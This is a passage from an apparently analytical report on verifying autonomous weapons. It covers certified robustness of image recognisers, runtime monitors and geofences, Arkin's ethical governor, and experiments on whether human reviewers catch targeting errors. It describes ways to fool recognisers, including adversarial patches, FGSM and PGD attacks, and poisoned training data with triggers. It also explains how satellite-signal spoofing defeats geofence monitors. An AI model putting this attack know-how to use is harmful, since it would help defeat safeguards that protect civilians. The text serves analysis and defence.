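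However, CertMask's voting rule may have a gap. Its masks overlap so that a fixed number of them, six in these tests, hide any patch. When the masked copies disagree, the system returns a label that appears exactly six times, if there is one, and otherwise returns the majority label. Suppose the six copies that hide the patch produce "truck", a seventh that hides nearly all of it also produces "truck", and the remaining copies, more than a thousand, produce "bus". "Truck" then has seven votes instead of six, so the system returns "bus". Unless a further condition excludes this case, PatchCleanser's lower figures are the safer guide.

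Both methods assume a single patch no bigger than the stated size. If the system crops its image so that a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills half of it, the crop covers 40 square metres, and 2% of that is a square about 90 centimetres across. The guarantee would cover a painted panel of that size, but not a pattern over the whole roof, two separate panels or a camouflage net. When the drone flies lower and the camera's view narrows, the same panel takes up a larger share of the image and may no longer be covered.

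A system can also raise an alarm when it suspects a patch, without trying to recover the right label, and this may be enough for a weapon that can hold fire. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extended this kind of guarantee to images that the classifier mislabels or whose masked copies disagree, which earlier methods could not certify. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the problem of certifying an image that already carries a patch when the system receives it. Such an image often fails the agreement test even if the voting recovers the correct label.

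Object detectors are harder to certify than classifiers. A detector searches a whole scene, draws boxes around the objects it finds and labels each one, as a drone watching a road must do. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that smoothing was designed for classification. The 2026 verification competition included a detector, a version of the widely used YOLO, but its designers had replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels.

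The proof required for this detector was also limited. The tools had to show that at least one box would still identify the same object after any small alteration. This rules out an attack that makes a real truck disappear. False detections, which are more dangerous for civilians, remain possible, because an attack could still make the detector report a truck on an empty road or around a family's tent.

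### A certified answer can be wrong

In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that users are likely to misunderstand all these guarantees. They say a certified radius is only the distance within which the label stays the same, although researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A change of label would be an error if the image is genuine and the label correct, but it might correct the label if an enemy has already altered the image and the label is wrong. The software computes the certificate in the same way in both cases.

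A useless classifier can have valid robustness certificates. For example, suppose a classifier ignores the image and always gives the same label with a probability of 0.75. Under the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5, every image has a certified radius of about 0.34.

Published experiments hide this problem because researchers know the correct label of every test image and count only correct answers as certified. A drone operator, who does not know the correct label, would see that the label "truck" is certified, but not whether the image belongs to the 66% that a test would count as correct and certified or to the images whose certified label is wrong.

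Their argument is strongest when the alteration is large. Suppose an enemy alters an image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.4, and the altered image has a certified radius of 0.64. The unaltered image lies within that radius, so it would have received the same label. The label may still be wrong, but the alteration did not cause the error. A certificate therefore rules out tampering as the cause if somebody can show that the enemy could not have altered the image by more than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label is safe from an attacker limited in this way. On a battlefield nobody can guarantee such a limit, because the enemy decides how much paint to use.

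They also describe ways certificates might make security worse. An attacker who can see the radius knows how far to search for an image that changes the label. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. That would be difficult with drones, since an enemy who recovered one intact could run its recogniser and compute the certificates. They worry more about "security theater". A buyer who believes that a system is guaranteed against attack may see no need for other defences, even though the usual certificates do not cover a rotated or shifted image.

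Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. Even that signal is noisy, since at least 18 of every 100 images in the ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues had the correct label but no certificate at a radius of 0.5.

### Certification as a minimum requirement

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already defended certification against similar doubts. They accept that each certificate is local, covering only images close to a given one, and that real attackers do not limit themselves to tiny changes. But they argue that a recogniser that fails when pixels change imperceptibly is unfit for security-critical work, whatever else it can do, so buyers should require resistance to such changes as a minimum. Nobody has mathematically defined what it means for two images to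 look the same to a person, so small numerical changes are a practical place to start.

They also argue that researchers have repeatedly published defences that others soon broke, and that a proof ends this cycle for the attacks it covers. They add that robustness may improve how a network recognises things. Mangal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies dogs by the tennis balls beside them. A recogniser might learn to identify military trucks by the mud around them. Training for robustness could help in unfamiliar places if it discouraged such shortcuts, but a certificate would not prove that it had.

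The case for making certification a minimum requirement depends partly on how much it reduces accuracy. Mangal and colleagues argue that, in theory, accuracy and certifiability need not conflict as long as images of different classes are far enough apart. In practice, certified networks were still much less accurate in 2026. The best network that Kaulen certified against two-level changes labelled 83.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the undefended networks that Lyu and colleagues tested managed 98% or 99%. The undefended networks had also learned from a much larger set of images, so certification does not account for the whole difference. Even so, an army that insisted on this kind of certificate could end up with a weapon that misidentified more vehicles when no one was trying to fool it. The case for requiring patch masking is much stronger, because it sacrifices almost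 no accuracy and covers changes an enemy could make with a paintbrush.

Tiny changes may also be the wrong minimum for a weapon because an enemy usually needs access to the image after the camera has recorded it to change individual pixels by chosen amounts. Someone with that access to a drone's computer might be able to replace the image or issue commands directly. The requirement makes more sense for a system like Avengers, where an enemy might tamper with footage as it passes through networks and files before analysis.

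### A test on radar images of vehicles

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to military use. The researchers worked with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds up a detailed image from radar echoes collected along a flight path. They chose 50 images from each of ten classes of ground vehicle in MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military targets.

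They attacked these images in four ways. FGSM changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and PGD repeats this with smaller steps. The other two imitate physical changes to the scene. OTSA adds radar-reflecting points to the vehicle, and SMGAA changes how the scene reflects radar and then simulates the resulting image.

Brignac and colleagues compared ordinary randomized smoothing with their own "semantic" smoothing. Their method uses an image generator to produce pictures of the same vehicle from other radar angles, classifies each picture and takes a majority vote. It adds no noise to the classifier's input. The table shows the percentage of images that each system labelled correctly.

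| Attack | No defence | Ordinary smoothing, σ = 0.002 | Ordinary smoothing, σ = 0.02 | Semantic smoothing, ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 20.00 | 94.72 |
| FGSM, strength 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 20.09 | 94.36 |
| PGD, strength 0.001 | 44.04 | 59.63 | 20.36 | 95.45 |
| PGD, strength 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.55 | 94.18 |
| OTSA, one added reflector | 59.19 | 62.91 | 17.36 | 90.90 |
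| OTSA, three added reflectors | 30.51 | 27.64 | 16.18 | 85.63 |
| SMGAA, one reflector | 53.94 | 60.27 | 17.82 | 91.63 |

All of these figures are test results. Brignac and colleagues report no certified radius for either method and give no theorem for semantic smoothing. The 94.18% under strong PGD shows only that the system resisted the particular altered images they made, not that it would resist every other alteration of the same strength.

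Ordinary smoothing's fall from 99.45% to zero is consistent with the theorem. With the 100 noisy copies used here, σ = 0.002 and the usual 0.1% failure rate, the largest possible certified radius is about 0.003. An attack of strength 0.005 on every pixel of a 128 by 128 radar image has an ℓ2 size of about 0.64, more than 200 times as large. Any certificates would have remained valid, but they would have covered only changes far smaller than those in the test.

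The results for σ = 0.02 show stability without accuracy. The system was right about 20% of the time whether or not anyone attacked it, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Cohen and colleagues train their classifiers on noisy images to prevent this, but Brignac and colleagues appear to have used an ordinary classifier, so the comparison may be unfair to ordinary smoothing.

The columns may not be strictly comparable, because their percentages seem to be based on different sets of images. The percentages in the smoothing columns fit a test set of 550 images, although the study describes 500. The percentages under attack without a defence fit a count over only the 495 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. However, the differences between the columns are far too large for this mismatch to explain them.

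The more serious limitation is that the attacks targeted only the classifier. An enemy who knew about the image generator could try to design an image that misled both. Other researchers have broken many earlier defences this way, but Brignac and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. The test also included no vehicles outside the ten classes. A generator trained only on those ten might redraw a baker's truck as the military vehicle it most resembles, and every vote would then be for that wrong class.

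### Changed conditions, poisoned data and lawful targets

These guarantees do not cover distribution shift, because a certificate applies only to images close to the one the camera recorded. If a recogniser does badly in snow, its wrong label for a snow-covered van may still be certified. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) discusses cases in which people act on a model's predictions and so change the world it was trained on. If an army attacks every truck its recogniser finds, the enemy may stop using trucks, and a larger share of the trucks on the road will then belong to civilians.

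Engineers can certify a classifier against a shift if they can describe the shift in advance. In one of the competition's tests, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the tools try to prove that the classifier reads all of them correctly. A proof covers only the slants that the generator can produce. Another test covers camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Nobody has a comparable description of everything that weather, smoke, battle damage and a new type of camouflage can do to a truck.

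Poisoned training data raise a different problem, because the certificate describes the finished network, however its developers trained it. A network that has learned from poisoned images to label bread vans as military trucks may do so consistently enough to earn a large certificate. Some poisoned networks misbehave only when the image contains a trigger, such as a sticker, and here a valid patch certificate gives partial protection by ruling out any trigger smaller than the assumed patch. Researchers have also adapted smoothing to limit the effect of a certain number of false training labels, but that requires a separate proof about the training process.

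A robustness certificate cannot show that a target is lawful, however much certification methods improve. A classifier always gives the same label to the same image, so two trucks that looked identical from above would receive the same label and certificate even if one carried ammunition and the other carried refugees.

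## Guarantees about where, when and how often a weapon may fire

Nobody can define exactly what a military truck looks like, which is one reason proofs about recognisers are so narrow. It is much easier to define a square on a map or a limit of three shots. Engineers can write such limits as short logical conditions that the weapon's software checks before every release. Negotiators in Geneva have discussed operational limits of this sort.

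Suppose a commander sends the drone to watch the road under the five rules below. The first rule depends almost entirely on the drone's own records, while the last depends on a lot of information about the outside world.

| Rule | What the software must know | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Make no more than three attacks | How many weapons it has released | A restart that clears the count |
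| Never fire without an approval signal | Whether a valid approval for this target has arrived | A forged signal, or an approval attached to the wrong vehicle |
| Stop after 20 minutes | Time since launch | A faulty clock |
| Fire only inside one square of the map | Where the drone is and where its munition will land | False satellite signals, wind or a bad map |
| Never fire near a listed site | The same, plus the list | A hospital that has moved or was never on the list |

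The proof of the first rule takes three lines. The count starts at zero. The software can release a weapon only when the count is below three, and each release adds one. The count therefore never exceeds three, even if the recogniser is wrong every time. If an enemy has poisoned the recogniser but cannot alter the counter, the rule still limits the system to three attacks.

Attacks are harder to count across a group of drones. If 20 drones share a limit of five attacks and jamming cuts the links between them, none can track how many attacks the others have made. Before launch, the commander can avoid this problem by allotting one attack each to five of the drones.

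The approval rule is useful under jamming because the drone cannot fire if the signal is blocked. Cryptography can make approvals hard to forge, but each approval must also apply to one vehicle and expire quickly, or the drone might use it on another. If the approved truck passes behind a building and the tracking software picks up the baker's truck on the other side, the drone could attack the baker with a valid approval. Engineers can prove that one approval permits one release, but they cannot prove in the same way that the tracker has followed the right truck.

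### Proofs about whole systems and about parts

Ideally, engineers would prove that the entire drone obeys the rules, from its camera to its warhead. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) did something similar for a simple robot steered by a neural network using a laser scanner. They calculated the starting positions from which the robot would never hit an obstacle. To do this, they divided the floor into regions where the scanner's readings vary in a simple way, then worked out which regions the network could steer the robot into next. The proof relied on assumptions that mostly fail on a road with traffic: an exact map of stationary, flat-sided obstacles, a simple model of the robot's motion and a scanner that always faced the same way.

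The tools have improved since then. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) cite safety proofs for an emergency braking system that cover a learned controller together with a model of the vehicle. They still consider complete verification of realistic systems with learned components out of reach. Ladner and colleagues also call neural network verification an open problem. Earlier editions of their competition allowed a small tolerance for rounding errors, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample, and the judges could count both answers as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter about inputs, but a counterexample that misses the required output by a tiny margin still earns full points, so contradictory answers can still both score.

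Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend proving properties of the parts and the connections between them. Each part has a contract that states what the part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A navigation unit might guarantee a position accurate to within seven metres, provided that the satellite signals are genuine. The part that enforces the map square can then rely on that accuracy. If an army retrains the recogniser, it does not have to prove the map rule again, as long as the new recogniser meets the same contract. The army would still have to repeat its accuracy tests on the recogniser.

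### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance goes further by letting engineers use a controller they cannot verify. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components. The first is a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, and the second is a simpler, less capable controller that is safe. The third is a monitor that selects which controller is in charge and switches to the safe one when the system nears a limit. Engineers have to design a new switching rule for each application.

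The monitor must switch to the safe controller early enough for it to succeed. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can reliably return the machine to a stable condition. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) certifies such regions and tests the resulting switch in two kinds of simulation and on a real platform, where it shielded a controller trained by imitation.

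Most of this work concerns collisions and staying on the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers limits closer to those a weapon would need. Before the vehicle carries out each high-level command, its monitor checks whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A similar monitor on the drone could reject a new target if flying to it would use up the 20 minutes.

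A weapon's monitor has to control both firing and flying. Withholding fire is one of the simplest safe actions, and a drone can do it at any moment before release. But if a ship's gun holds fire because its monitor has lost the position signal, an incoming missile may kill the crew. Flying is harder to make safe for a one-way drone, which carries its warhead wherever it goes. Its fallback would have to disarm the warhead and bring the drone down away from people.

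### A worked fence

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle must not cross. To stay inside, a drone has to start braking some distance before the boundary. FOCA's *How to apply for an operational authorization based on SORA*, a Swiss aviation guide to a standard risk assessment for drone flights, adds up five distances to find this margin. For a multirotor drone flying at 10 metres a second, they are:

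- 3 metres for error in the satellite position
- 3 metres for error in holding that position
- 1 metre for error in the map
- 10 metres of flight during a reaction time of one second
- 5.1 metres to stop

The last figure is v²/(2g tan θ), where v is the speed, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and θ is the drone's tilt angle while braking, here 45 degrees. The total is 22.1 metres.

The proof uses the same numbers. The monitor triggers a stop when the measured distance to the fence falls to 22.1 metres. Since the first three errors add up to at most 7 metres, the true distance is then at least 15.1 metres. The drone covers up to 10 metres before it reacts and up to another 5.1 metres while braking, so at worst it stops exactly at the fence.

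Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a faster drone needs a much larger margin. At 20 metres a second the margin would be about 47 metres. A fixed-wing drone can't hover and has to turn round instead, and FOCA calculates a margin of 195.9 metres for one flying at 30 metres a second. In a square with one-kilometre sides, the slow multirotor could use 91% of the area and the fixed-wing drone only 37%.

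A drone inside the fence can still drop a bomb that lands outside it, so the rule also has to cover the predicted point of impact, with an extra margin for the blast. FOCA estimates how far a multirotor would travel if it fell out of the sky. From a height of 93 metres, at 10 metres a second, it would land about 44 metres further on. A bomb released at the same height and speed would go about as far, so a drone 22 metres inside the fence could hit something 22 metres outside it.

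Each number in the proof is an assumption that could be wrong. If a tailwind raised the drone's ground speed from 10 to 15 metres a second, the drone could end up as far as 11 metres past the fence, by the same formula. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) measured where an automated ground vehicle stopped, over 50 runs in each of nine configurations. In one configuration, it stopped on average about 37 centimetres short of the danger zone. But the vehicle sometimes stopped far too late when it was also running a server, or when higher speed was combined with slower position signals. An average is a poor guide to the worst run, and an army that wanted a reliable reaction time would benefit from giving the monitor its own processor.

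### False positions and false times

*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a test flight in which a drone briefly crossed its fence several times, possibly because of faulty position estimates, although no enemy was interfering. Deliberate interference can produce much larger errors. If false satellite signals shift the drone's measured position by 500 metres, the monitor may calculate that the drone is 200 metres inside the fence when it is 300 metres outside, and allow it to fire. That error is about 70 times the 7 metres assumed in the proof.

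Ukrainian drones have met this kind of interference over the Baltic. According to Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026), Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad broadcast counterfeit satellite signals strong enough to take over a drone's navigation. Lithuania counted 36 of these transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025. Several Ukrainian drones bound for Russia ended up over NATO countries, and on 19 May a Romanian fighter shot one down over Estonia. Russia denies steering them. The drones may or may not have carried geofences, but a geofence that took its position from their satellite receivers would not have stopped them.

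The four-cornered fence specified in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) shows how completely such a rule can depend on one instrument. Its inputs include the aircraft's satellite position, the accuracy of that position and the aircraft's speed. A receiver that has locked on to a well-made false signal may still report excellent accuracy, and a second satellite receiver would probably accept the same signal. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copying a component gives little protection against faults that all the copies share, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

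Ukraine's newer long-range drones carry cameras, antennas that filter out false signals, and inertial sensors that estimate position from the drone's movements. Inertial estimates drift, but a monitor can allow for this by widening its error margin over time. If the estimate could drift by a metre every second, then after about eight minutes even a drone that appeared to be at the centre of the one-kilometre square might be outside it, and the monitor would have to forbid firing. Armies most want autonomy where jamming is heavy, and a monitor that allowed for drift would often forbid firing there. Navigation by camera could keep the margin small, but if it relies on learned recognition of the terrain, the fence is only as reliable as that recognition.

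Time limits are easier to protect, because a drone can measure them with a simple counter that starts at launch and ignores satellites. The Estonian broadcaster ERR, citing *The Telegraph*, reports that Russia also transmits false times that are off by years or even decades. A drone that relied on them and was set to stop at two o'clock might never stop if its clock jumped back 20 years. False times can also crash a drone's computer, so engineers should build the release circuit so that it cannot fire if the monitor crashes.

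### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's design for blocking unlawful attacks, which he calls an "ethical governor", works in a similar way. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks, and checks each proposed attack against encoded rules. These rules include prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking cultural property, and obligations from the rules of engagement, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The governor permits an attack only if the system has identified the target with enough confidence, no prohibition applies and an obligation calls for the attack. It then searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians.

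Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because its rule forbade attacking a target that the system had identified and that was near a cultural landmark.

Engineers could verify the logic of that rule completely, since it joins two yes-or-no statements. But somebody or something still has to establish whether each statement is true. If the cemetery were missing from the map, the second statement would be false and the rule would not apply. It also would not apply if the same soldiers were burying a comrade in an open field.

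The case shows why it matters what a rule does when information is missing. A rule that requires something to be present, such as an approval, blocks the attack, but a rule that requires something to be absent, such as a nearby landmark, lets it go ahead. Designers can sometimes turn the second kind into the first, for example by allowing attacks only in places that a person has recently checked for protected sites.

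In the other scenario, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor selected a release point that would damage neither building but might kill whoever was in the taxi. This was acceptable under a grid that set five levels of military necessity against four levels of civilian harm. At the highest level of necessity, the grid permitted even "high" harm, with no upper limit. Arkin and his colleagues called the values purely hypothetical. Even with better values, a proof could show that the software follows the grid, but not that the grid captures what the law means by "excessive" or that the taxi holds one person rather than five.

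Arkin also wanted the system to report to military lawyers after the event. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that he hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. Hyman thought nobody could predict whether the Pentagon would use the design.

### Weapons that cancel an attack

Two Australian researchers, Scholz and Galliott, propose something less ambitious in *AI in Weapons*. People would still choose the targets, and the weapon could decide only to abort an ordered strike. It would do so if it unexpectedly detected a sign of surrender, a protected site or a protected symbol such as a red cross. They call this MinAI, for minimally just AI, and contrast it with the "MaxAI" of Arkin's governor, which has to reason about everything that is permitted.

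In the smaller design, the module can only cancel attacks, so it can never start one that people did not order. Engineers could prove this without knowing anything about the recogniser. Even a module that detected only half of all red crosses would be worth having for the hospitals it detected. But a cancelled missile has to come down somewhere, and commanders might order riskier strikes if they trusted the module to catch mistakes.

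An enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. Scholz and Galliott reply that this would be illegal, and that armies could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also limit the module to symbols that the attack's planners did not expect. If the planners already know about a red cross and have concluded that it is a trick, the attack goes ahead and the system records their decision. This is a sensible answer to cheating, but it means the module cannot help when the planners have wrongly dismissed a real hospital.

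An enemy, or even weathering, could also hide a real symbol from the recogniser. Scholz and Galliott discuss an experiment in which altered stop signs fooled a classifier every time. Other researchers found that an object detector read the same signs correctly, which is encouraging but shows only that those signs didn't fool that detector. Scholz and Galliott accept that more research is needed, and suggest sharing the software and images openly so that people can test them. Sharing them would also let an enemy practise against the module, although an enemy would gain little by hiding a red cross on a genuine hospital unless it wanted the hospital attacked.

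### Turning legal duties into rules

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the law requires distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions in each attack. None of these is a condition on where, when or how often a weapon fires. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) explain why even a single simple goal is hard to specify. Someone who wants a robot to clean a room could specify its movements, the kinds of dirt to remove or how the floor should look afterwards.

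An engineer specifying the duty to spare civilians faces a similar choice. A ban on actions, such as firing within 200 metres of a listed school, is easy to check but covers only part of the duty. A rule about objects, such as never attacking a vehicle with a family in it, covers more but needs a recogniser that can detect the family. A limit on results, such as expected civilian deaths, comes closest to the law but is the hardest to check. Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot directly check properties that depend on hidden facts or future events. Expected civilian harm depends on both, because it depends on who is inside the vehicle and who will walk past before the bomb lands.

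A monitor can partly check whether precautions were taken. It can require two kinds of sensor to agree, or 30 seconds of observation, before each attack. It can't establish that no other precautions were feasible, because that depends on what else the commander could have done. Proportionality is harder to specify, because the expected military advantage may depend on plans that aren't in the drone's data. A monitor could enforce a ban on attacking whenever the software detects a civilian, but the ban would sometimes be stricter than the law, and it wouldn't protect civilians the software failed to detect.

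Some ethical requirements can also be only partly verified. A verified log can show who approved the weapon's release, but not whether that person thought about the lives at stake. Mercy is even harder to guarantee, because a soldier who spares a lawful target is not following any rule that an engineer could encode.

These limits can still be useful even if engineers do not encode the whole law. A commander can study the road, judge that an attack there in the next 20 minutes would be lawful, and set the limits to match. The monitor then keeps the drone from attacking at places or times the commander never considered, provided that its position and clock are right. The smaller the square and the shorter the mission, the less can change after the commander's decision. But the baker can drive into the square in a minute, and if the drone then requests permission to attack his truck, the area,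 time and number rules will all permit it.

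## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

When the baker's truck passes every check on area, time and number, a reviewer may be the last safeguard before the drone fires. Reviewers can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. A reviewer who rejected every nomination would never approve a mistaken attack, but would also make the weapon useless. A fair test therefore has to measure both how many wrong nominations reviewers stop and how many correct ones they let through.

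### Experiments with the public

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft-recognition task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

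Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. Because about half of the recommendations were correct, about half would have contradicted the participant's first answer. If participants rarely switched when the adviser agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of all disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how experience with AI affected whether people switched their answers after AI advice. They estimated the chance of switching at 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. The harder rounds raised that chance by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by less than two.

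However, changing an answer can be reasonable, because someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Even in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when people defer to a machine than about whether a competent reviewer would catch its errors.

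*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight greyscale images, each for about two-thirds of a second, with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot then gave its opinion, which disagreed with the participant at random half the time. The participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

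In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases was 54%, compared with 72% for first answers overall. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed in 67% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had told them it could be wrong. Its appearance hardly mattered, since people reversed in 65% of disagreements even with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box.

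Participants could not check the robot's opinion. The symbol was gone, so looking longer at the image did not help, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues accept that the task does not resemble real military procedures. A reviewer who can zoom in on the baker's truck and see mattresses is much better able to check the machine's label, so the result is more relevant to a reviewer who sees only a blurred shape and the label.

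### When adding a person helps

Broader research compares people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on tasks such as classifying images and making diagnoses. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

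| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against a person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
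| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 90% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right only 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

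This seems to favour Cummings's case for certification. If a weapon really identified targets better than people, adding a reviewer would, on these averages, make identification worse. But most accuracy scores count wrongly rejecting a target and wrongly approving one as equal mistakes, whereas a reviewer of nominations can only prevent attacks. In the road example, a recogniser correctly nominated 900 military vehicles and wrongly nominated 99 civilian ones. A reviewer who rejected 60% of the wrong nominations and 20% of the correct ones would reduce attacks on civilian vehicles from 99 to about 40 but let 180 military vehicles escape. Total errors among the nominations would rise from 99 to about 220. An army might dislike that trade-off, but the lower accuracy score would not show that the reviewer had saved civilians.

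The averages may also underestimate what people could do with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone with this feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse without it (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

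The pattern was clearer when the AI explained its advice. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero, while explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Still, it makes sense that explanations would mainly help people who have had a chance to learn when to believe them.

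### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Researchers have recently begun to test military reviewers, who have training that the public lacks. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

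About half of those trials involved correct advice, so the chance of following wrong advice was roughly twice as high. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, that chance was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record, changing their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

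Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to military education. That is plausible, but West Point selects its students as well as training them. The cadets were also already better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the comparison group. The study did not train some cadets and leave others untrained.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers interpret as algorithm aversion. But the trial counts match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of that advice was correct. To reach 45% of those rounds, participants would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes many participants who had already given the right answer and kept it. If so, it is poor evidence that cadets distrust good advice.

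*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is a larger study that used a more realistic system. Three researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. One of the three, Shereshevsky, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, but more detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

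These results count against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. They do not establish that soldiers catch its mistakes, because willingness to approve nominations is different from the ability to tell good ones from bad. Someone who approved 80% of strikes recommended by officers and 70% of those recommended by AI would show algorithm aversion, but might still approve most of the AI's wrong nominations. Soldiers who trust both sources equally might also accept recommendations from either too readily. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

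Advice can also change what people think is right. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 48% of cadets changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

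The experiment had no control group that answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But it raises a problem for the reviewer's role as a moral agent, because a person may make the final decision and still let the adviser determine which considerations seem most important.

None of these experiments reproduces a reviewer's working conditions. In the aircraft and missile tasks, participants saw at most a dozen or so cases. No lives depended on their answers, and no commander was waiting for them. Online volunteers and first-year students also lack an experienced analyst's knowledge of what a military site looks like.

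The aircraft task also differed from real use in its error rate. About half the advice was wrong, and an army would be unlikely to field a recogniser that bad. A reviewer whose system is right 99 times in 100 might see one error in a morning and have little practice at spotting them. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore seem more alert in laboratory tests with many errors than they would be at work.

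### The Patriot shootdowns

Air-defence crews have worked with automatic target identification for decades, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how difficult review can be. On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border misidentified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery shot down the aircraft, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, much longer than the ten seconds in ARI's account.

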